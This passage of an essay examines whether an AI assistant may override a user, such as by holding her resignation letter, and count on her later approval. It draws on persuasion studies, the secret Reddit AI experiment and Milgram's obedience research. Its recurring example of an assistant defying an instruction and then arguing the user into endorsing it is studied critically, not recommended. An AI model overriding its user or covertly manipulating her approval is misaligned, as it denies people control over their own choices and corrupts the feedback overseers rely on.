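| Objectors whose letters it holds | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Approvers whose letters it sends | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Objectors among those whose letters it holds | 10% | 4.7% |

The second model is less accurate but probably better. With it, 60 fewer people face a delay they would have resented, and 90 fewer get a delay they would have welcomed. That is an improvement if overriding an objector is more than one and a half times as bad as failing to help an approver. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, so a developer who reports only accuracy has assumed that they are morally equal.

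A designer also needs to know whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. Among all the people to whom it gives a 90 per cent chance of approving, about 90 per cent should approve. But a model that says "90 per cent" for each of the 1,000 users is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. The Brier score helps to reveal this:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability of approval, and y is 1 if the person approves and 0 if she objects. Lower scores are better. Predicting 0.9 for everyone scores 0.09. The second model scores about 0.074 if it gives the 150 flagged people a probability of 0.6 and everyone else 0.953, the true rates in the two groups. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement over predicting the base rate for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction; here it is about 0.18. Each flagged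 person is still more likely to approve than to object, so a developer who aimed only for accuracy would hold those letters too.

Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Their twins' probabilities were well calibrated in both conditions, but the skill score was 0.03 with demographic data only and 0.28 with interviews and surveys.

Comparing average confidence with average accuracy is an even weaker test. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older model, to predict how 605 synthetic patients would choose between donor kidneys. They generated the patients from a statistical model of real patients' answers. After seeing one earlier choice by each patient, GPT-4 was right 75.5 per cent of the time, and its average stated confidence was 75.6 out of 100. With five earlier choices, it was right 80 per cent of the time and about 79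 per cent confident. The averages match well, but they don't show that GPT-4 was right more often when it was more confident.

A designer should report how many objectors the model misses, how many approvers it wrongly flags, and how many objectors remain among the people the system acts on. The report should also include the score of a model that uses only the base rate, and break the figures down by group. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the twins were least accurate for the people whose own answers changed most over two weeks, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the model.

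### Testing a forecast after acting on it

The table above assumes that someone knows what all 1,000 people would say about a delay, which nobody does once the assistant is in use. The assistant holds 850 letters and, if everyone answers, 40 people object. It sends the other 150 letters immediately, so those users have no delay to judge. The developers can calculate that 4.7 per cent of the people whose letters were held objected, but they can't tell whether the model missed 40 objectors out of 100 or 40 out of 50.

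They could find out by holding some letters at random, whatever the forecast, but this would mean overriding people who are predicted to object, just to test the prediction. Recording forecasts without acting on them is a good way to test predictions of what people want now, but it can't test predictions that they will later endorse a delay, because there is no delay for them to endorse.

Earp and colleagues suggest testing the P4 by asking patients about their treatment preferences when they are close to losing the capacity to decide, and again if they recover. Researchers could then compare the P4's prediction with both answers and see how often the two answers differ.

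Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Kim, in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, imagines a system that correctly predicts that someone is likely to withdraw from other people. If it gets her effective help, she becomes more sociable and the prediction looks wrong. If it responds by showing her fewer unfamiliar activities, she may withdraw further and the prediction looks right. Kim recommends comparing cases where the system withholds its prediction, shows it without acting on it, or acts on it. The people who assess the results shouldn't have seen the prediction.

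Sharadin argues in *Predicting and Preferring* that patient predictors based on machine learning pose a special danger of changing the preferences they are meant to predict. Training rewards accuracy, and a model can become more accurate either by predicting a patient's preferences better or by changing them to match its predictions. In Sharadin's invented dialogue, software called Happy Patient predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The patient prefers surgery, so the doctor offers some gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps and complains that the patient is hurting the software's score. Sharadin thinks that before developers test a predictor on patients, they must show that it has no incentive to shape preferences, but finds no existing method for showing this.

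This danger can arise when people use such tools while they are well, though an unconscious patient seems safe from it, since nothing can now change what she wanted last year. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns someone's priorities by taking her through imagined scenarios. Earp and colleagues also mention a proposal to have a P4 fill in a person's advance directive for her to check. She might approve the draft because it expresses what she already wanted, or because reading it led her to want what it says. Later endorsement always carries this danger, because the person judges the act after it has happened.

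### Choosing to fit a prediction

People may change their behaviour merely because they believe an AI has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The contents are already fixed when she chooses, so taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking only Box B. But if she believes that the AI can foresee her choice, she may take only Box B because she expects that people who do so will find it full.

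The AI had not really predicted anything, but 41 of 100 participants took only Box B, giving up a sure dollar, when they thought it had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided the contents. In a second, larger study, 42 to 45 per cent took only Box B with an AI and about 15 per cent with a random process. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The effect also occurs with human predictors. In three imagined situations, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 10.6 per cent of the time with no prediction, 26.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 36.6 per cent with a human expert's.

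In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the "prediction" after each one. The system always predicted that some would take both boxes and that the others would take only Box B. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. The rise came from the first group, as more of them began to take both boxes. Ordinary learning could explain much of this, since Box B was always empty for them and taking it alone earned nothing. But a company that tracked only accuracy would have thought its system was getting better at predicting people's choices.

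These participants were choosing between boxes, and their pay depended on the prediction. They weren't judging something an AI had done to them, so the experiments don't show that people will approve of an act because an AI expected them to. Still, telling the user "I thought you would thank me" might affect what she says at breakfast. The assistant could withhold its forecast until she has given her opinion, but she will probably want to know first why her letter is still in the drafts folder, and an honest explanation would reveal the forecast.

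## Persuasion by AI and agreement afterwards

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the researchers posted more than 1,500 comments from 34 accounts without disclosing that an AI had written them.

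The researchers compared three kinds of comment. For the first, a language model argued with the post. For the second, another model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, and the reply used those guesses. The third came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, so the researchers were training directly on signs that people had agreed afterwards. The system produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose the best. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers checked the comments for harmful content before posting them.

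The team's draft paper, since withdrawn, reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Some of that success may have depended on lies. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a background, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor among the invented people.

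The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the topic's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". They appealed to the benefit to society and didn't claim that the posters would be glad of the experiment.

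The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. They called it "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, and users objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the profiling. Reddit banned the accounts and called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

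The deltas could be sincere despite the anger. Someone who changed his mind about public transport because of a good argument may keep his new opinion after learning that an AI wrote the argument, and still think that nobody should have experimented on him. His delta shows that he agreed with the argument, not that he endorsed the way the AI persuaded him. The people who complained may not be the people who awarded deltas, so we can't tell from the complaints how many of those persuaded would endorse the method. Finding out would require asking them whether they still agree with the argument and whether they endorse how the AI persuaded them.

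### How far a conversation moves people

AI can also change people's minds when they know they are talking to an AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence tailored to what they had said. A control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The main analyses cover 2,044 people, according to the study's corrected data record from September 2026.

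The correction followed a warning from *Science*, which had published the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They reported that the corrected results were similar in size to the original ones. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments, so the basic result looks reliable.

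The largest study of political persuasion is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in a typical condition, moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among people contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

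The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they did this. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with the fact-heavy strategy, compared with 78 per cent with the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

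In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. They asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Standard GPT-4o gave similar results. The newer GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, but three other recent models complied and were persuasive in both directions.

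In the first two experiments, people also thought that the AI promoting the theory had better arguments and gave them more new information. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, people gave higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theory. Neither result suggests that people can reliably recognise a misleading AI. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem among Claude users who gave good ratings despite their false beliefs.

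AI has also outperformed skilled human persuaders in written conversation (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). But most of these experiments pay people to discuss a chosen subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. Some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

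Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was not statistically significant. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure, the hidden persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's. The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned, and the rest usually saw only a sentence or two.

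### Raising approval without improving the act

An assistant that has held back a user's resignation letter doesn't have to wait weeks for a chance to persuade the user, because the user will ask about the letter in the morning. Its situation is closer to a single open conversation than to a hidden campaign of persuasion.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that an assistant holds letters for 100 users and asks each of them the next morning whether it was right to do so. Fifty say yes. The developer had planned to keep the feature only if at least 60 per cent of users endorsed it, so it fails. The developer then adds a follow-up conversation, in which the assistant defends the delay before asking the question. Of the next 100 users, who are otherwise similar, 65 say yes:

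P(endorses | letter held) = 0.50

P(endorses | letter held, then conversation) = 0.65

The feature now passes, although the assistant holds the same kinds of letters for just as long and is no better at choosing which to hold. The 15-point rise is smaller than the 21 points Velez and colleagues got from one conversation about a basic income, though people may be harder to persuade about something that happened to them than about a policy they rarely think about.

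As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, training could produce such a conversation without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar on purpose by training a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, then having the chatbot use the reply predicted to change it most. For the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

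The extra approval may have some value, since some of the 15 might have learned something relevant, for example that resigning that night would have cost them a bonus. One way to check is for the assistant to send another group's letters immediately, as instructed, and then defend that decision in a conversation just as long. If approval of sending also rises from 50 to 65 per cent, the conversation can probably produce approval for either choice, and the 65 per cent is no reason to prefer holding. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found roughly this symmetry with conspiracy theories.

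Waiting would remove part of the effect. If about 40 per cent of it remained after a month, as in the political experiments, approval would fall to about 56 per cent, below the developer's threshold. The effect could fade at quite a different rate for held letters, and users might also change their minds in that month for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

### Telling people and asking again

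Another way to test the approval is to tell people how an AI influenced them and then ask again. Psychologists use a similar procedure, called debriefing, after experiments that involve deception. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tried something like it with 2,012 regular ebook readers. Each chose a book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

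When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22 per cent of those who used the search engine. Only 22 per cent of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Everyone then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, people made that choice again.

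In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only around a third had kept it at first, so the drop was equivalent to roughly one in seven of those people. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices even after learning about the persuasion.

That is a fair description of what people did, but it doesn't show that they endorsed being steered. Their only alternative to keeping the book was a dollar. A reader who resented the chatbot and would have preferred a different novel might still think the one she had was worth more than a dollar. Her decision to keep it shows at most outcome approval. To measure later endorsement, the researchers would have had to ask whether it was all right for the chatbot to push the book on her.

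In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults on behalf of a campaign. Some people saw no disclosure, some saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to hide its goal. The label alone made practically no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Seeing the instructions halved the chatbot's effect on opinion. It also made people rate the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

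People can come to agree with a position without approving of the method used to persuade them. Those who saw the instructions still moved towards the campaign's position by 6.3 points on average, but they thought less of how it had tried to persuade them. A survey with questions only about the policy would have missed their lower opinion of the method.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, and this had a larger effect. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that it matters a great deal what people learn:

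| What people learned | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which books were sponsored, from a warning and labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Before and during the chat | 56% chose a sponsored book, against 61% without labels; not a significant difference |
| How the chatbot had promoted books (Salvi and colleagues) | Afterwards | The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points |
| That the content was AI-generated (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during the chat | Opinion moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label |
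| The chatbot's goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during the chat | Opinion moved 6.3 points |
| Which manipulative tactics it was using (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | During the chat | Belief moved 3.3 points, against 15.3 without the interface |
| Which of its claims were false (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues) | Afterwards | Belief fell 19.2 points |

The last result is encouraging because it shows that people can give up a belief that an AI has just talked them into. But after the correction, their belief in the conspiracy theory was 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. They may have learned facts they lacked at the start, or the correction, which was itself a conversation with an AI, may simply have persuaded them again. If a debriefing can push people past their starting point, their answer after it isn't necessarily their real opinion.

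In the case of the held letters, a debriefer who tells users that the assistant manipulated them might lower approval from 65 per cent to 40, and the lower figure would be no more trustworthy than the higher one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, warn that asking people whether a system changed them can predispose them to say yes.

### Who asks, and what they ask

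The developer could have an independent party, who gains nothing from a high approval rate, question the users. This person could give every user the same short account of what the assistant did, then ask whether she is glad that the letter didn't go out and whether the assistant was right to hold it without telling her. The assistant then couldn't choose the wording or argue with users until they agree. But if the questions come after the follow-up conversation, the persuasion has already happened. The independent party should ask once before the assistant defends itself and once afterwards, and the developer should publish both sets of answers. In the invented example, readers would then see the 50 as well as the 65.

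The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows why direct questions are useful. People who received hidden persuasion trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages, so a company that tracked only trust and usage would have concluded that nobody minded. But when asked directly in the final survey, they were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

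A stricter safeguard would limit covert influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They point out that people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. The participants in Velez and colleagues' study had at least agreed that they might be shown persuasive material, but the Reddit users had not.

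Without such a limit, training on ratings might favour influence that people don't notice. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to messages that the hidden persuader had already answered. They scored both sets of replies with a reward model, which predicts what users will like. The covert replies scored higher, and the difference came from the cases where the open version mentioned a basic income. Covert influence can also be strong. In the bookshop, a chatbot instructed to hide its intentions got 41 per cent of people to choose a sponsored book, and fewer than 10 per cent could identify what it had promoted.

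But a ban on covert influence would not prevent the rise from 50 to 65 per cent, because the assistant can announce that it is about to defend its decision and then defend it very well. People readily recognised the single conversation that moved opinion by 21 points as an attempt to persuade them.

### Persuasion by evidence the person can check

An AI can sometimes be justified in changing someone's mind. The man who stops believing that aircraft are spraying chemicals to control him is better informed, and he might reasonably be glad that somebody argued with him. His agreement deserves more weight than the delta that the Reddit poster awarded to an invented trauma survivor, because he can check the evidence without trusting the AI. He can look up whether the trails are condensation, for example, but the poster had no way to check the survivor's story. The man's new belief also rests on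 reasons he can defend as his own, which is roughly what Howard required of approval that somebody else has caused.

One experiment gives some support for treating true evidence differently. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was then much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 4.6 points, but it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and often argued against the theory instead. Under this rule, people moved more than twice as far when the AI argued for the side that was usually right. Their agreement was therefore at least weak evidence that the AI was right, which it had not been when the AI could lie.

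The rule didn't remove the problem, because an AI can mislead people by selecting true facts. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each statement wouldn't reveal what the AI had left out. Few people would check every statement anyway, since the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims in a typical conversation when it relied on facts.

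An assistant that wanted approval worth having would therefore say less. At breakfast it could show the user her letter, the notice period in her contract and the time she wrote to her manager, and let her decide. She can check all of these, and she might conclude from them that resigning in the night would have been a mistake. They don't establish whether the assistant was entitled to stop her, and on that question she may reasonably give more weight to what she thought before the assistant began to explain.

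## Milgram's obedience experiments and why people approve afterwards

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, led several hundred people to believe they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. When critics said he had mistreated them, he replied partly by reporting that most said they were glad to have taken part, an answer they gave after reading his account of why the experiments mattered. An assistant does much the same when it defends its decision to hold a letter and then asks the user whether the decision was right.

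### What the participants believed

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first full version of the experiment. Forty men volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory and learning, and earned $4.50 each. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

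The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a generator, from 15 to 450 volts. The only real shock was a sample that the teacher received beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he went silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that about 1 per cent would.

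Many of the men were very distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter. One observer watched a confident businessman turn into "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. In the best-known later version, the learner also complained about his heart and screamed.

The participants had agreed only to a memory study, although they did sign a form. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, quotes the script, in which the experimenter produced the form while paying the participant and told him the project was "not dangerous". The form released Yale from legal claims but didn't mention deception or severe stress, so signing it was hardly prior consent to either.

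### Baumrind's criticism and Milgram's reply

The psychologist Diana Baumrind published a reply to Milgram's article within a year, *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), which argues that a participant has a right to expect the psychologist to care about his welfare. According to Gibson (2019), in *The Obedience Experiments*, she didn't think the findings justified the stress, and she doubted that the participants had escaped lasting harm. She would have allowed such experiments only if participants knew about the danger of serious after-effects and the researcher had shown that he could restore their well-being.

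Milgram answered that the extreme tension was unexpected. This was misleading, since Russell found that his research proposal of January 1961, written months before the main experiments, had predicted "extreme tension" in some participants. He also distinguished momentary excitement from harm, and offered two kinds of evidence that nobody had suffered lasting harm. A psychiatrist had examined 40 participants whom he considered most at risk and found no long-term damage. And Milgram had sent everyone a questionnaire, which he said 92 per cent returned:

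| Feeling about having been in the experiment | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Very glad | 43.5% |
| Glad | 40.2% |
| Neither sorry nor glad | 15.1% |
| Sorry | 0.8% |
| Very sorry | 0.5% |

Of the 92 per cent of participants who replied, 83.7 per cent were glad to have taken part and 1.3 per cent were sorry. The missing replies can't change the result much. Between 77 and 85 per cent of all participants were glad, depending on whether none or all of the other 8 per cent were. At most, about 9 per cent of all participants were sorry.

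Milgram relied more heavily on this evidence in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, where he wrote that the central moral justification for the procedure was that participants judged it acceptable. But the question in the table measures outcome approval. A man could be glad to have learned how easily he gives in to authority and still think that Yale had no right to teach him this way. The psychologist Herbert Kelman had made a similar objection in 1967. He accepted that such an insight could be valuable, but asked whether researchers have a right to give disturbing insights to people who didn't come for them.

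Steven Patten, another critic, argued that Milgram's defence would also excuse the participants, even though Milgram regarded full obedience as a moral failure. If the value of the research justified putting people under stress, a teacher who believed he was serving science could justify the shocks in the same way.

Milgram later suggested describing an experiment to other people in advance and going ahead if they found it acceptable, which he called "presumptive consent". It resembles an endorsement forecast, but uses other people's present opinions in place of the participants' later ones. Those opinions could mislead him if people wrongly predicted what would happen. The Yale students expected almost everyone to stop early, so if they had approved, they would have had in mind an experiment in which few people learned anything bad about themselves.

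### What people knew when they answered

In a passage of his first article headed "Interview and dehoax", Milgram says that he arranged a friendly reconciliation between the participant and the learner and tried to reduce any tension. For decades, most readers assumed that he had told everyone the shocks were fake. The Australian writer Gina Perry used the Yale archive and interviews with participants for her 2013 book *Behind the Shock Machine*, and found that he usually hadn't told them this.

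As Russell explains, about 600 people in conditions 1 to 18 heard a second false story. The experimenter told them that the warning labels on the generator were meant for "mice and small rats" and that the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. They went home believing that the shocks were real. Only people in conditions 19 to 24 learned the truth the same day. Milgram didn't tell the others that day because he feared that word would spread around New Haven and spoil the experiment for later participants.

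The second story did not reassure everyone. According to Truthdig's *Beyond the Shock Machine*, one participant checked the death notices in the local newspaper for at least two weeks to see whether he had helped kill the learner.

In a version Milgram never published, participants brought a friend, neighbour or relative, who secretly agreed to play the learner. Russell quotes a conversation between Milgram and a man who had given his friend every shock. Milgram told him that the shocks weren't real, and suggested they tell the friend that the man had known this all along. If the friend then forgave him, the forgiveness would be based on a lie that Milgram had proposed.

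The 600 learned about a year later that nobody had received a shock (Griggs, 2016, *Milgram's Obedience Study*). After the experiments ended, Milgram mailed the questionnaire to about 800 participants with a report that explained the deception and why he had thought it necessary (*New Insight on a Famous Study*, The American Scholar). So most people probably received the truth, Milgram's defence of what he had done, and a request for their opinion in the same envelope. The question about being glad began by referring to the report they had just read, which told them that they had taken part in "the first efforts to understand" obedience scientifically.

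Part of the participants' gladness may have been relief. A man who had worried for months that he had hurt someone had good reason to feel better when he learned that he hadn't, but he had worried only because Milgram deceived him.

The timing also weakens Milgram's claim in the 1974 book that participants' acceptance was his main justification for continuing the experiments, because the questionnaire went out too late to inform that decision. While the experiments were running, he had only what participants said in the laboratory or soon afterwards, when most of them still believed they had given real shocks.

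A 1970 experiment supports the suspicion that the explanation mattered. Kenneth Ring, Kenneth Wallston and Michael Corey put people through a similar procedure and varied what they told them afterwards. Gibson reports that participants were generally positive if they heard a full explanation that also justified how they had behaved, and more negative if they heard no explanation. Researchers could look for a related effect in Milgram's records by comparing conditions 19 to 24 with the earlier ones. Everyone received the report, but only people in the earlier conditions had believed for months that the shocks were real. The comparison would be rough, because the conditions also differed in other ways.

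### Were they really happy?

Perry concluded that Milgram's accounts of his own research were unreliable. The more closely she looked at the experiments, the more contrived and unconvincing she found the results. She met participants who were still upset decades later, and she eventually threw away her copy of Milgram's book.

In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) studied the questionnaire replies in the same archive and came to a different view of the participants. They think the participants' happiness most needs explaining. The American Scholar quotes a man who was "very delighted" to have been part of the project, and another who disliked giving the shocks but had complete confidence in the instructor. In all, 64 per cent said the experiment hadn't bothered them at all once it was over, although some participants reported nightmares and depressing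 thoughts.

Under Haslam and colleagues' theory of "engaged followership", participants did something unpleasant because they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals, and they later felt good about it for the same reason. Griggs adds that participants answered almost a year after the stress, and that by then the report had reminded them only of the science. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants were confused or troubled until Milgram convinced them they had served a noble cause.

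The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. If 64 per cent weren't bothered afterwards, perhaps a third were, and Perry may have met some of them. Her interviews show what the distress could be like but not how common it was, since the people who agreed to meet her may not have been typical. Nearly everyone answered the questionnaire, but they did so just after receiving Milgram's report. A person could also have been badly shaken in 1961 and sincerely glad in 1962 to have taken part.

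They disagree more about what was wrong with the experiments. Perry emphasises the deception and the harm to participants. Haslam and colleagues see the main ethical problem as Milgram's promotion of an ideology in which science justifies hurting people. Their account may damage his defence more, even though it accepts that participants were happy. If he persuaded participants that the experiment was noble, their approval was sincere, but he had helped to produce it.

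Other researchers doubt that devotion to science explains why people obeyed. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz analysed interviews held immediately after the experiments and found that science came up in only 6 of 91. According to the British Psychological Society, they think the questionnaire replies are later justifications influenced by Milgram's explanation. In the interviews, participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, argue that this is consistent with their own theory. Whichever explanation of the obedience is right, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that participants who said they were glad in 1962 had felt that way in 1961.

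### Approving of what one has done or chosen

People can also come to approve of something without anyone arguing for it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. When two of a person's thoughts conflict, such as "I am a decent man" and "I shocked a stranger", he feels uncomfortable and may change one of them to relieve the discomfort. For example, he could decide that the shocks were necessary for important research.

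In a 1959 test, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid some of them to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to +5, enjoyment ratings averaged −0.05 among students paid $20, +1.35 among those paid $1, and −0.45 among those who told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify lying, but students paid only $1 had to persuade themselves that they had meant what they said.

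*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) tested a later version of this method with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after researchers stressed that they were free to refuse. A second group wrote the same kind of essay with little sense of choice, and a third wrote a neutral essay. The people who were told they could refuse didn't change their minds more than those given little choice, although dissonance theory predicts that they would, because they had no excuse for what they wrote. Vaidis told the Association for Psychological Science that the results call into question whether this method provides robust evidence for dissonance.

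However, both groups that argued against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, compared with the group that wrote a neutral essay. So people shift towards what they have said, perhaps simply because they have just thought of arguments for it. Some commentators defended the theory and criticised how the replication had varied people's sense of choice. In reply, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) points to small samples and other weaknesses in much of the earlier research. The dispute is mainly about why people shift, and for Milgram's participants the shift itself may matter more.

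Another line of research concerns ordinary choices. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had women rate household products such as toasters and radios, choose one of two to take home, and rate them all again. He looked at how far apart the two products had moved:

spread = (change in rating of the chosen item) − (change in rating of the rejected item)

When the two products had started with similar ratings, the chosen one's rating rose by about 0.32 points on an eight-point scale and the rejected one's fell by about 0.53, a combined shift of 0.85. Women who were given a product rather than choosing one rated it no higher afterwards. For half a century psychologists took such results as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

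In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen identified a statistical flaw in this reasoning. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the toaster. If she rated both products many times, the toaster would average 6 and the radio 5, but the first time she happens to give both 5.5. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it. Her second ratings are 6 and 5, so the spread is 1 point even though her preferences never changed and her choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed. Chen and Risen also had people rate everything twice before choosing. The items they later chose had already risen relative to the ones they rejected, so the choice couldn't have caused the rise.

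Researchers can correct for the flaw by subtracting the spread in a group that chooses last. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw and still found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. This mechanism therefore seems fairly well supported, though most of the choices were minor, such as between snacks or holidays.

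It applies better to Milgram's participants than to someone whose refusal has been ignored. They had volunteered, and each decided whether to press the next switch. The user who told her assistant to send the resignation letter didn't choose for the assistant to hold it. If her choice changed her preferences at all, it probably made her keener on resigning. In one of the corrected experiments, by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people's preferences didn't shift when a computer chose for them.

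But people can also be mistaken about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at once in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Even counting those who said later that something had seemed wrong, they detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they usually explained the choice without difficulty, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

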